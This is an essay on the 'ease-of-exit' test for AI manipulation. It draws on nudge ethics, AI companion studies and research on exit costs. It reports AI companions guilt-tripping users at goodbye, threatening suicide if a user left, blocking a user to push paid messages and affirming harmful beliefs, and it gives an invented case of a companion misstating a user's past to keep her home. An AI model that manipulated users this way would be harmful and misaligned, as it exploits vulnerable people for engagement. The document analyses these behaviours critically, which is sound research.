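# Ease of exit as a test for manipulation by AI systems

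## Judging influence by how easily a person can leave

The ease-of-exit test is a proposed way to judge whether an AI system's influence on people is benign by how easily they can leave, refuse or undo it. The easier this is, the more it counts in the system's favour. Leaving can be hard because it takes time, effort or money, or because it causes distress or the loss of data, skills or relationships.

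This idea draws on the ethics of nudging (steering people through the way a choice is laid out), research on obstructive interface design, subscription law, studies of AI companions, the theory of how people can keep the power to stop or change an AI system, and the economics of irreversible choices. Outside these fields, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes the exit costs of cult members as investments and sacrifices that accumulate during their time in the group. Much of this work was not about AI, so applying any given finding to AI needs a separate argument.

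### Five things a user might leave

Suppose a woman pays a monthly fee for an AI companion, a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship with its user. Many people have somewhat similar relationships with chatbots. In the survey behind Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a third of that group considered theirs a friend. The woman might want to leave any of five things, and the drawbacks of leaving differ for each.

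Ending a conversation is the smallest form of exit, and nothing technical prevents a user from saying goodnight and closing the app. But Chen and Hiniker (2026) found in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that AI companions ended nearly every exchange with a question inviting more conversation. The researchers interviewed 16 young adults with present or past AI romances and collected chat histories from 13 of them. Some apps also respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure, which *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) measured.

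Her subscription is a matter of billing and account settings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions "roach motel" subscriptions, which are very easy to start and take much more effort to cancel. With a companion, payment can become tied to affection. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had an AI boyfriend that would block her during arguments. Winning it back used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more.

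The relationship can continue after a user deletes the app. Another interviewee had decided to delete her companion after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A third wanted to quit his platform but could not stick to it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which draws on the same 16 people, describes a stage after the break-up in which users often came back or came to see the relationship differently. Being able to return does not always help users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, found that people who chose a clearly final ending reached closure more readily, while those who blamed the platform for a change and thought it reversible got stuck in long attempts to repair it.

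A person can stop using an AI system and still keep a belief it reinforced. A 23-year-old told her AI companion that she was the kind of person who gives up when things get hard. The companion replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "a very smart thing to do." She came to trust it more and to seek its judgement more often. She could cancel her account today and still hold that belief in ten years. No setting removes it, and she would have to notice where it came from before she could drop it.

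Last, she may have let the system act for her by answering her messages, choosing what she buys or managing her calendar. To leave, she needs a system that stops when she tells it to (called corrigibility in AI safety), and she needs to be able to do the work herself. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) distinguishes rational delegation, where a person keeps the underlying ability or at least knows what she has given up, from "preference inversion", where she prefers the help after losing the ability and doesn't recognise the loss. Someone in the second situation may never try to leave.

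### Influence, persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Influence is anything that shapes what a person believes or does by steering her decisions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses the term this way, as the category that includes persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion.

Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons that she can evaluate. Coercion means restricting her options until the only rational choice left is the one the coercer intends. Both definitions come from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which points out that the target of either usually knows what is going on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead uses "persuasion" for every attempt to change a belief or behaviour and treats manipulation as the harmful kind. The narrower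 sense of persuasion is more useful here because it separates honest argument from other kinds of influence.

As a working definition, manipulation is influence that steers a person by bypassing her judgement or exploiting its weaknesses, without force or honest reasons. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main proposals into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is essentially hidden influence, but most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and these are hard to miss. Shlomo Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), suggests that perhaps no definition will capture manipulation.

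One episode from Chen and Hiniker's interviews shows how much the classification of a case depends on the definition of manipulation. A user told her Character.AI companion that she wanted to break up, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. On the pressure account, this is a clear case of manipulation because the reply attaches a penalty to not complying. Susser and colleagues would probably call it a failed attempt at manipulation, because the use of guilt was obvious. Carroll and colleagues hold that a person who is aware of an influence and does not assent to it is being coerced. On the working definition, it is manipulation. Proponents of all these views could agree that the reply made leaving harder, and part of the appeal of an exit test is that evaluators might be able to use it while the definition is still disputed.

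### What an observer can and cannot see

Carroll and colleagues place manipulation by AI systems on four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. We can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram with nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the quantity that training optimises. If a path runs from the decisions through some fact X to that quantity, the system has an incentive to control X. Suppose a developer trained our user's companion to maximise the minutes she spends chatting. A path would then run from the companion's messages, through her loneliness, to those minutes. The companion still might not exploit her loneliness, because training may have been too weak for it to learn how. A system without the incentive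 could also manipulate by accident.

The intent criterion is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. Researchers do not agree on what counts as such reasoning. One candidate definition requires that the action was at least as good as the alternatives according to the system's own world model and utility function. In a language model, both are implicit and spread through the network's internal numbers, so an outsider cannot read them off directly.

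Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her is an unreliable way to measure this, because she may be wrong about how the system works, its designers do not fully understand it either, and people tend to answer yes to questions of this kind. It is also unclear what she would have to be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. Our user knows that she is talking to software but may not know what a developer trained it to maximise.

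Judging whether an AI system harmed a person requires comparing how she fared with how she would have fared without it, because people change for other reasons too. Even with a good comparison, someone has to decide which changes are bad.

An alternative to judging influence by ease of exit is to count manipulative moves in the transcript. Akbulut and colleagues did this in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden goal. In one condition the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, in another they gave it only the goal, and a control group read one-sided information cards. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it succeeded. A count of cues is therefore a poor guide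 to effects on people. The researchers could still see the cues, but they had written the hidden goal themselves, an advantage that nobody inspecting a commercial product from outside has.

The problem gets worse when the system acts on the user's behalf. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation in such systems, and advertisers or platform operators may shape what an agent does through contract terms and default settings that the user never sees.

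### The argument in premises

The case for the ease-of-exit test can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Manipulation is hard to observe directly.
2. An influencer who serves the person has little reason to make leaving hard.
3. The difficulty of leaving can be observed.
4. Therefore difficulty is evidence of manipulation, and ease is evidence against it.

The argument has a gap. Difficulty is evidence of manipulation only if it is more common among manipulative influencers than among benign ones. The premise about motive covers only the benign ones, so the argument must also assume that manipulators make leaving hard fairly often. With that assumption, both halves of the conclusion follow, but difficulty can be much stronger evidence of manipulation than ease is evidence against it. In an invented example, 60% of manipulative systems and 10% of benign ones are hard to leave, and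 an evaluator starts out thinking a given system is equally likely to be either. If she finds it hard to leave, the probability of manipulation rises from 50% to about 86%. If she finds it easy to leave, the probability falls only to about 31%.

The premise about motive can be challenged with examples from commerce. A company with an excellent product also earns more when customers stay, and may make cancelling tedious for that reason alone. If half of all benign systems were hard to leave, finding a hard exit in the example above would raise the evaluator's estimate only from 50% to about 55%. Good things are also hard to give up, even when nobody obstructs the exit. The people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* reported better wellbeing, milder symptoms of mental disorders and new social skills, yet some described the same relationships as a drug they could not quit. A defender of the test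 will reply that only imposed difficulties in leaving should count, meaning those that the influencer created or kept and that the person neither chose nor benefits from. It is unclear whether evaluators can make this distinction in practice. A well-meaning influencer also sometimes has a reason to block a path, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a man who manipulates a friend to keep her from going back to an abusive partner.

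The unstated assumption, that manipulators tend to make leaving hard, may be even weaker. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way she decides among them. If so, the typical manipulator does not need to make leaving hard. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) applies a similar idea to humanlike AI, arguing that users do not defend themselves against a system that feels non-coercive, so their surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. A companion that has persuaded its user, on false grounds, that her friends do not understand her can offer one-click cancellation with little risk that she will use it.

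The claim that difficulty can be observed seems true of the subscription, since anyone can count the screens between a customer and a cancelled account. It is less clear for a relationship, where the difficulty is largely grief, or for a belief, where it is not obvious what one would measure. How long someone has used a system also matters. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* makes the point that influence accumulates over repeated exposure and varies with the user and the setting. An evaluator who opens an account and deletes it an hour later learns little about how hard it is to leave for someone in her second year of use.

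### A strong reading and a weak one

People who find the test attractive may have either of two claims in mind. The strong claim is that ease of exit makes influence benign, so if our user can leave without trouble, whatever the companion does to her while she stays is acceptable. Yashar Saghai proposed a related condition in the ethics of nudging, called easy resistibility, which requires that a person could effortlessly oppose an influence if she did not want what it pushes her towards. The weak claim is that ease of exit is only evidence that influence is benign, and other evidence can outweigh it.

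The strong and weak readings differ on a companion AI that lies to its user about her friends but lets her cancel in one click. On the strong reading, its influence is benign. On the weak reading, the easy cancellation is some evidence that the influence is benign, but the lies are much stronger evidence that it is manipulative. One convincing case of this kind is enough to refute the strong reading. The weak reading is compatible with any number of such cases, as long as hard exits are more common among manipulative systems than among benign ones, which would take data to establish.

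The three premises support only the weak reading. They describe inferring something hidden from something visible, but on the strong reading nothing is hidden, because how easily a person can leave settles whether she is being manipulated. The strong reading therefore needs a different defense, most likely the view that a person who stays when she could easily leave has consented to the influence she is under. The hardest case for that view is a user who no longer wants to leave because the system has changed what she wants.

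## Influence that is easy to resist

Philosophers dealt with changed wants before AI companions existed, when they debated how far governments and employers may steer people's choices. The oldest worked-out version of the ease-of-exit test comes from that debate. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) defines a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes what they do without forbidding an option or much altering their economic incentives. It adds that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". A cafeteria can nudge people by putting fruit at eye level, but banning junk food would not count as a nudge.

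Thaler and Sunstein admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". Their ideal was "one-click" paternalism, which a person can opt out of with a single click, but some of the policies they favoured required more effort. For example, a worker whose employer has enrolled her in a pension plan typically has to fill in and return a form to leave it. They thought that any fixed limit would be arbitrary and asked only that the burden of opting out, including mental effort, stay small.

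Limiting the expense and effort of opting out is not enough to prevent objectionable influence, as subliminal advertising shows. A viewer faces no fee or form if she wants to choose differently, but she may have little control over what she chooses. Thaler and Sunstein tended to think subliminal advertising objectionable, even if a government announced beforehand that it would use it, because nobody can see it at work and so nobody can monitor it.

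### Resistibility as a measure of control

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) places influences on a continuum from fully controlling to fully noncontrolling, as *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) explains. Coercion is always controlling, while persuasion never is, because the person willingly accepts the reasons she hears. Influences that use neither threats nor reasons fall at various points along the continuum, depending on how far a person can resist them. But Faden and Beauchamp did not define the point at which such an influence leaves a person substantially in control, and they acknowledged that they had no analysis of resistance.

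Saghai, a bioethicist, tried to supply both. In the definitions below, A is the influencer, B is the person influenced, and X is what A wants B to do.

- Choice-set preservation: B has at least the options she had before A tried to influence her.
- Substantial noncontrol: B could easily not do X if she did not want to do X.
- Resistibility: B is able to oppose the pressure to do X if she does not want to do it.
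- Easy resistibility: B is able to oppose that pressure effortlessly if she does not want to do X.

On this account, a person keeps her freedom of choice under an influence exactly when her choice-set stays intact and the influence is fully or substantially noncontrolling. Easy resistibility is the criterion for deciding whether an influence is substantially noncontrolling. Saghai then spells out what the ability to resist easily consists of:

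1. B can become aware of A's pressure on her.
2. B can inhibit the inclination to do X once the influence has triggered it.
3. No influence or circumstance significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of these two capacities.

In practice, the third condition rules out the most. Saghai lists time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, mental load and submission to perceived authority among the things that weaken resistance. An influencer fails the condition by creating such circumstances or by picking a moment when the person is already under strain.

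Saghai calls an influence a "nudge" only if it works mainly through quick, shallow thinking and meets all these requirements. An influence that works the same way and leaves every option open, but is substantially controlling, is a "behavioural prod". The distinction matters for any test based on exit, because a prod leaves a person as many ways out as a nudge does.

### Saghai's cases

In the Cafeteria example, a manager puts healthy food at eye level at the start of the queue and unhealthy food at the end, where customers are least likely to see it. A customer who wants cake can walk on and take some. Saghai counts this arrangement as a nudge.

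A television advertisement for a medicine, by contrast, fails the third condition. A monotonous voice reads the side effects while the screen shows butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist, but not easily, because the pictures distract them from the warning and lead them to associate the product with pleasant feelings.

The Asparagus-Lovers case comes from a real experiment. An investigator created a false memory in participants by suggesting that they had liked or loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. They later reported liking asparagus more, having a stronger desire to eat it and being willing to pay more for it. The investigator removed no options, and anyone could have declined the asparagus. Saghai still treats the case as a model example of a prod, because the investigator had misinformed people about their own tastes and they had no reason to check.

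The case known as Deposit Contract is awkward for a test based on exit. A patient gives her doctor a sum of money, and the doctor returns it in instalments as she meets agreed goals, such as losing weight. Giving up costs her money, so the pressure is hard to resist, but she chose that pressure when she agreed to the arrangement. Saghai classes it as a disincentive that the patient imposes on herself. An evaluator who counted every difficulty of leaving against the influencer would wrongly judge the doctor manipulative. Commitments of this kind are one reason to count only the difficulties that someone else imposes.

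In a fifth case, campuses in Montana told students that 81% of the state's college students have four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Saghai counts the accurate campaign as a nudge but would not count one with an inflated figure, because students expect the authority addressing them to be truthful and so are less wary. The posters could look identical, and a student could ignore either without effort or penalty.

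Saghai never claims that an influence is acceptable because it is easy to resist. Such an influence can still be wrong, for example because the influencer has no right to interfere, and a controlling influence can be justified, as when the state coerces someone to prevent harm to others. Saghai's criterion, which the ease-of-exit test most resembles, therefore doesn't support the strong reading of the test, on which an easy exit makes influence benign.

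### When there is no contrary wish

Saghai draws on psychology to explain how a person could notice an influence that works below the level of deliberation. Unconscious processes monitor what she is about to do, compare it with her aims and draw her attention to a mismatch. This works best when her preferences, goals or beliefs are strong and settled.

A person's ability to resist an influence depends on what she wanted beforehand. If the influence conflicts with an aim she already has, she is likely to notice. But it may instead help her do something she already had in mind. A policy of giving patients generic medicines by default works against those who choose brand names for no good reason, and helps those who would like generics but do not know what they are called.

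An influence may also create a preference where there was none, and Saghai concedes that the criterion does not apply to such cases. Easy resistibility depends on what B could do if she did not want to do X, but someone who is indifferent has no such wish and cannot derive one from her earlier aims. Such influences do not qualify as nudges, although Saghai adds that they may not be substantially controlling either. Replying to the philosopher Brynn Welch's criticism of the definitions, Saghai wrote in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013) that such influences may or may not be easily resistible. The criterion alone does not settle the case on either wording.

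This limit also applies to the ease-of-exit test as a whole, because the test depends on the same "if". The woman with the AI companion can close her account easily if she wants to. That shows an evaluator how easily she could act on a wish to leave, but not where her wish to stay came from. If the companion produced that wish, the ease of leaving is little evidence that it didn't manipulate her. This limit probably applies more often to chatbots than to cafeterias. Most people have tastes in food before they enter a cafeteria, but few can have settled views on how many evenings a week to spend with an AI companion, or which worries to bring to it, before they first try one.

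However, the limit applies only to preferences that a person could not have derived from what she already cared about. A woman with no opinion about AI companions may care a great deal about her friends, which gives her a reason to resist when she starts spending fewer evenings with them. Saghai also thinks it debatable how often health campaigns create preferences from nothing. An evaluator could reduce the problem by recording what users care about before they start using the system. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether the system created the preferences of a contented user who could easily leave.

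Ease of exit is hard to use as a test when an influence replaces a wish the person already had. In *Should 'nudge' be salvaged?*, Wertheimer describes a man with diabetes who has resisted every attempt to make him exercise. Someone tells him that diabetes may cause impotence, and now he wants to exercise. Wertheimer asks whether this influence is substantially controlling. Saghai's reply did not take up the case, but the definitions suggest that if the warning is true and the man weighs it as a reason, this is rational persuasion and not controlling at all. The speaker is then cleared because the reason is honest, not because the man could easily skip the gym. The same difficulty arises with an adaptive preference, where a person's situation has shaped her wishes so that she no longer wants what she cannot have or has been steered away from.

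### Whether resisting requires knowing

Saghai's first condition has encouraged an argument that a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent. De Marco and Douglas (2023) reconstruct its premises in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*: a nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist, it is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it, and she can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent. If the argument were right, a hidden influence could never pass an exit test, and evaluators could fail a system as soon as they found that users had no easy way to discover what it was doing.

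Whether the last premise holds depends on what "transparent" means. Some theorists call a nudge transparent if the nudger would be willing to defend it in public, but that willingness doesn't make anyone aware of anything unless the nudger acts on it. De Marco and Douglas find the premise close to true by definition if "transparent" means that the person could easily discover the relevant facts. A weaker version of the premise may also hold if "transparent" means that the nudger has told her those facts. They include how the arrangement affects choices and that someone set it up for that purpose.

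They then reject the premise about awareness with a counterexample. Giovanni, the head of a company, wants his staff to buy the more expensive, unhealthy snacks in the cafeteria. He has them placed at eye level and doesn't tell the staff. Jacob, an employee, has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body. He sees the snacks, looks for something healthier and takes it. He does not know that placement affects what people choose, or that anyone arranged the food with that in mind, and he may have no easy way of finding out. Even so, he easily resists the nudge.

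De Marco and Douglas conclude that a person resists a nudge whenever she intentionally acts contrary to what it is meant to make her do, whatever she knows about it. One might object that Jacob felt no pull and so had nothing to resist. They answer with the case of Liliana, a colleague on a diet who knows as little about Giovanni's scheme as Jacob does. She is a little tempted by the food, but she reminds herself why she made her plan and leaves the food behind. A critic could still insist that a person resists a nudge only if she means to defy it. But then a display of healthy food would count as hard to resist for every diner who could not easily discover its purpose, including those who walked past it without trouble. De Marco and Douglas find it hard to believe that there is a strong reason against such a display.

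The counterexample succeeds against Saghai's first condition as originally worded. It is weaker against Saghai's reply, published ten years before the counterexample, which replaced awareness of pressure with the capacity to recognise a conflict between one's goal and one's response. Saghai says that this recognition can be nonconscious and that people often control themselves through habit, which is how Jacob controlled himself.

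Both Jacob and Liliana, however, walked into the cafeteria with a goal that the nudge opposed. A person without such a goal has no conflict to alert her, so knowing about the influence may be her only protection. Jacob is therefore a poor model for a new user whose AI companion is shaping her wants as she uses it.

Disclosure can even make an influence harder to resist. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer who enrols staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them that this is meant to raise their savings. Some employees will take the announcement as advice from people who know better and find it harder to opt out. In the limited research that De Marco and Douglas cite, telling people about a nudge often did not change how well it worked. Telling users of a companion app that its replies are designed to keep them talking might therefore not make it easier for them to stop. Evaluators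 would have to measure disclosure and ease of exit separately.

### Doubts about the criterion

Wertheimer calls resistibility "an elusive concept" and asks whether an influence could be easy to resist and yet hardly ever resisted. Default settings suggest that it could. Sunstein reports in *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic* that many people stick with a default even when changing it is very easy. One reason is inertia, and another is that people assume someone sensible chose the setting. If so, a low cancellation rate is weak evidence that cancelling is hard, and people who would be better off leaving may not leave even when it takes a single click. Saghai lists deference to perceived authority among the things that undermine resistance, so it is still unclear whether he would accept a default that works by suggestion.

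Bovens, in *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, raises a different problem with the words "if she did not want to". Suppose a campaign makes people want Coke. Someone who wants a Pepsi can still drink one, so the condition, read literally, is trivially easy to meet. Bovens concludes that the condition must be about whether people who crave Coke but wish they did not could act on that wish. But then some admirable campaigns count as controlling. If a campaign against child abuse works so well that parents who used to hit their children in rage could no longer do so even if they wanted to, Bovens does not see how it has failed to respect their freedom of choice.

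Saghai replies to such critics that the degree of control is one morally relevant feature of an influence and does not by itself make the influence right or wrong. It matters most when the choice affects the broad shape of a person's life. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it makes the criterion less useful as a test for manipulation. If we found that users could not easily resist a system, we still would not know whether it was doing them harm or good.

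Bovens would look at the process instead. A health ministry might insert subliminal pictures into television programmes and list them all on a website. Viewers could then find out about the pressure, but Bovens expects they would still be upset if the pictures coaxed them into becoming organ donors. They have no part in the change, whereas people in the cafeteria have some part because they come to like healthy food by choosing and eating it.

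Critics also dispute verdicts on individual cases. Bovens thinks people can easily recognise what advertisers are doing when they show pretty pictures over a list of side effects, and that participants in the asparagus study could just as easily notice that someone was pressing them. Saghai replies convincingly that the researchers had presented their questionnaires as a study of food preferences and personality so that participants would not suspect an attempt to change their tastes. But Saghai also concedes that deception leaves the capacity to resist intact and at most undermines its use, and that whether a particular deception is easy to resist is an empirical question. An evaluator therefore cannot judge ease of resistance from the type of technique and has to find out how well real people resist it.

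It is not settled what counts as resisting an influence. In a blog post, De Marco describes a cafeteria manager who wants to sell pudding but misreads a memo about placement and puts the salad at eye level. A customer who takes the salad goes along with the effect of the layout but defeats the manager's intention. De Marco concludes that people use "resisting" both for opposing an influence and for opposing someone's attempt to influence, and leaves open what opposing an influence amounts to. The distinction is useful for evaluating AI systems because an evaluator can study whether users are able to oppose a chatbot's effect on them even when nobody can establish what the chatbot or its developer intended.

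In *Doing good by stealth*, Ashcroft asks who should be allowed to nudge and how anyone can hold them to account. Knowing that a nudge is easy to resist does not answer either question. Saghai agrees that researchers need to examine trust and authority more closely before anyone can decide when nudges are legitimate.

### Whose ability counts

The same message may be easy for one person to resist and nearly impossible for another. Faden and Beauchamp recognised that resistibility depends on each person's psychological vulnerabilities, but for public policy they proposed an objective standard, the predictable reaction of the average or normal person. Saghai adopts this standard for influences on groups and adds that the average should be that of the target population. Mathematicians, for example, resist misleading statistics more easily than most people do, so the standard must not presuppose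 unusual skill.

A test of whether the average user can resist an AI system's influence can miss the users who cannot. Suppose 95 of every 100 users find a chatbot's pressure easy to resist, while the other five are lonely or ill and cannot resist it. The chatbot would easily pass the test, but in a service with a million users, it would substantially control 50,000 people. Saghai argues that a policy that merely nudges most people may affect a vulnerable minority more strongly, and that its makers are responsible for any effects they could reasonably have predicted. Thaler and Sunstein go further and sympathize with "asymmetric paternalism", the principle that policies should help the least sophisticated people most while burdening the most sophisticated as little as possible.

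Judging influence by what an average person could resist is also harder to justify when the influence comes from a chatbot. A cafeteria manager has to choose one layout for everyone and knows little about each customer, whereas a companion chatbot talks to one person at a time, often after months of hearing about her fears and habits, and can fit its words to them. It is fairer to judge the chatbot by what that particular user could resist, given what she had told it. Evaluators who cannot study every user could compromise by reporting results separately for groups likely to find resistance hard, such as people who are isolated or in distress, and requiring the system to pass in each group.

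### The conditions applied to a chatbot

In an invented exchange, the woman with the companion mentions late on a Friday night that she may visit her sister on Sunday. The companion replies that those visits always leave her drained and proposes a quiet Sunday together. She can still visit her sister, close the app or cancel her subscription, all without penalty.

Whether she can become aware of the pressure depends on what she wanted before. If she was looking forward to the visit, the suggestion clashes with her plan and she may well notice the pressure. If she was already half inclined to stay at home, the suggestion clashes less and the reply will feel like sympathy. The second condition is easier to meet, because she only has to refrain from writing to her sister to cancel. If she had no feelings either way about the visit, and nothing else she cared about was relevant to it, Saghai's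 limit applies and the conditions don't determine whether the influence is easy to resist.

The third condition is the problem. She is tired, and after confiding in the companion for a year, she treats it as an authority on herself. The word "always" may also be false. If earlier conversations show that she complained after one visit out of six, the companion has misinformed her about her own past, much as the investigator did with asparagus. On Saghai's account, that makes the reply a prod.

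If it were noon, the woman were rested, and she really had come home exhausted every time, the same reply would probably pass, even word for word. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would need to know the time of day, the earlier conversations and something about her state of mind. An evaluator who checked only how quickly she could cancel her subscription would pass both.

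## What makes leaving costly, and which costs count

Good jobs and happy marriages are hard to leave too, so an evaluator who treated every difficulty in leaving as a warning sign would often flag benign influence.

Sorting exit costs by their source could reduce the false alarms. In the less favourable version of the earlier invented example, 60% of manipulative systems and 50% of benign ones are hard to leave, so a hard exit is barely evidence of manipulation. If the evaluator counts only the costs that the provider imposed, she will miss some manipulative systems, so perhaps 45% of them will still look hard to leave. But if the figure for benign systems drops to 10%, a hard exit raises the probability of manipulation from 50% to about 82%.

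There is no standard way to do this sorting. Even for religious groups, where there is a good deal of research on people who leave, Bok (2025), in *Religious Exit Costs*, found little systematic theory about the forms that exit costs take. Five kinds cover most cases, though a single obstacle can belong to more than one of them:

- **Imposed costs:** the influencer created or kept them, and the person did not choose them and gets nothing from them.
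- **Lost benefits:** the person gives up something that was good for her.
- **Costs caused by other people staying:** leaving is harder because her friends or colleagues have not left.
- **Costs chosen in advance:** she made leaving harder on purpose, to help herself keep a resolution.
- **Side effects of use:** the cost grew as she used the product, although nobody designed it.

### Imposed costs

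Political philosophers have long debated how hard a religious or cultural group may make it for members to leave. Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), argued that a liberal state should let a church be as autocratic as it likes, provided that members can disobey with no penalty in this world except expulsion. People who leave or are expelled "may not be subjected to gratuitous losses". A church whose members could beat up defectors without fear of the law would violate this condition, but a church that stops treating defectors as members would not, because leaving means losing membership.

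The same distinction applies to the woman with the AI companion. If she leaves, she will lose its conversation, which no provider could prevent. But if she also loses three years of photographs that she uploaded, that loss is gratuitous, because the company could return them. Needless steps in a cancellation process are gratuitous too, and burdens like these count most heavily against a provider.

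An imposed cost can make a formal right to leave useless. The Peace of Augsburg, a 1555 settlement between Germany's Catholic and Lutheran princes, allowed subjects who rejected their prince's religion to emigrate. Barry notes that they first had to pay off their debts to the prince, which could be economically impossible. He compares this to the position of modern writers who stress a right of exit without insisting that people really be able to use it.

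Susan Moller Okin made a similar point on behalf of women in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), where she asked for "realistic" rights of exit. Her opponent, Chandran Kukathas, defended a formal right to leave. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), he says the scope of any such right depends on the group, the society outside it and the status of the person leaving. Okin's standard suits the ease-of-exit test better, since an evaluator wants to know what a user would actually face on leaving. A delete button gives every user a formal right to leave, but a user with nobody else to talk to may find it very hard to press. However, the provider doesn't cause many of the things that make exit unrealistic, so an evaluator who adopts Okin's standard has even more need to separate the costs the provider causes from the rest.

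Beliefs can also keep a person from leaving, but whether they count as costs is disputed. Barry thinks a belief affects which opportunities someone takes without changing the opportunities themselves. On his view, a member of a sect that considers every book but the Bible sinful has the same opportunity to read as any other literate person with a library nearby. Bhikhu Parekh, whom Barry was answering, thought that a course of action is not an opportunity for someone who lacks the capacity, cultural disposition or knowledge to take it.

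Suppose our user stays because she believes her companion would suffer without her. On Barry's view she is as free to leave as anyone, but on Parekh's she may not be. For a test of manipulation, how she came to believe this matters more. The obstacle counts as imposed if the companion told her so, because the provider's product then created it, but not if she picked up the idea from films.

### Lost benefits

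If the conversations do the user good, losing them is a cost of leaving that does not count against the provider. The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to see some attachment as even useful. In 1970 he wrote that when a product or an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Voice usually takes time and effort, while Hirschman treated exit from a product as generally costless unless the customer feels loyal to it. Loyalty makes exit harder, but it also gives people a reason to stay and push for improvements.

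This suggests that evaluators should test voice as well as exit. If our user can tell her companion to stop bringing up her ex-husband, and it stops for good, she has less need for a way out. A provider whose users are attached to its product looks worse if it also ignores their requests for changes.

It can be hard to tell whether a benefit is real. An AI companion that discouraged its user from seeing her friends may now be relieving loneliness that it caused. One check is to compare her life after leaving with her life before she started using it. If leaving would put her back where she was, she would be giving up a real benefit. If it would leave her lonelier than before, the additional loneliness is harm from using the product. This check is rough, because she might have lost touch with her friends anyway.

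### When other people stay

Some products are hard to leave mainly because other people still use them. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) separated this reason from the others in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To give the students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers said they would later pick a dollar amount at random and offer it to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

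The researchers then changed what would happen to everyone else. In one version, they would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate, and presumably some of them would. In another, all participants at the university would deactivate together. The average answers of current users were as follows:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits and others carry on | asks for $55 | asks for $47 |
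| Some other participants quit too | asks for $39 | asks for $37 |
| All participants quit together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Students would have to be paid $55 to give up TikTok, as the first row shows, but the average user would pay $24 to go without it for a month if everyone else did too. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might therefore overestimate how much students benefit from TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Among users who wanted everyone to deactivate together, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. Non-users would pay even more than users to have the platforms switched off. The researchers found no such trap for a mapping app, which has no social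 side.

Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Among Instagram users, 46% put a negative value on the platform. Among TikTok users, 60% did, yet only 33% said in the survey that they would prefer to live in a world without it. Perhaps some liked the idea of a month off together but did not want the app to disappear for good. The sample also consisted of students, who are unusually active users and see each other every day. Still, the experiment shows that people can demand a high price to leave a platform on their own while wishing it did not exist. The original paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), finds that the two platforms left students better off by the standard economic measure, but worse off once harm to non-users was included.

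A cost of this kind is not in itself evidence of manipulation. Telephones are also hard to give up alone, but that doesn't mean telephone companies manipulate their customers. The cost starts to count against a provider when the provider deliberately makes the fear worse, for example if an app sent a former user daily notices about what her friends had posted without her. Bursztyn and colleagues consider features that make the fear worse a particularly good target for regulation. AI companions probably create less of this pressure than social media, because the conversations are private. AI assistants at work may create more, since an employee who stops using one can look slow next to colleagues who still do.

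### Costs chosen in advance

People sometimes make it harder to change their minds because they expect to be tempted. The patient in Saghai's Deposit Contract gave her doctor money that she would get back only if she met her goals. The user of a companion app might similarly ask it to lock her out after eleven at night and to make her wait a day before she can change the setting. An evaluator should not hold these barriers against the provider, because the person asked for them.

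A cost belongs in this category only if the user wanted it to strengthen her resolve, so agreeing to it is not enough. Someone who clicks through to an annual plan has agreed to pay for twelve months, but she accepted the term to get a lower price, not to strengthen her resolve. This is an ordinary trade, and it counts against the provider only if the provider hid the term or gave her little in return.

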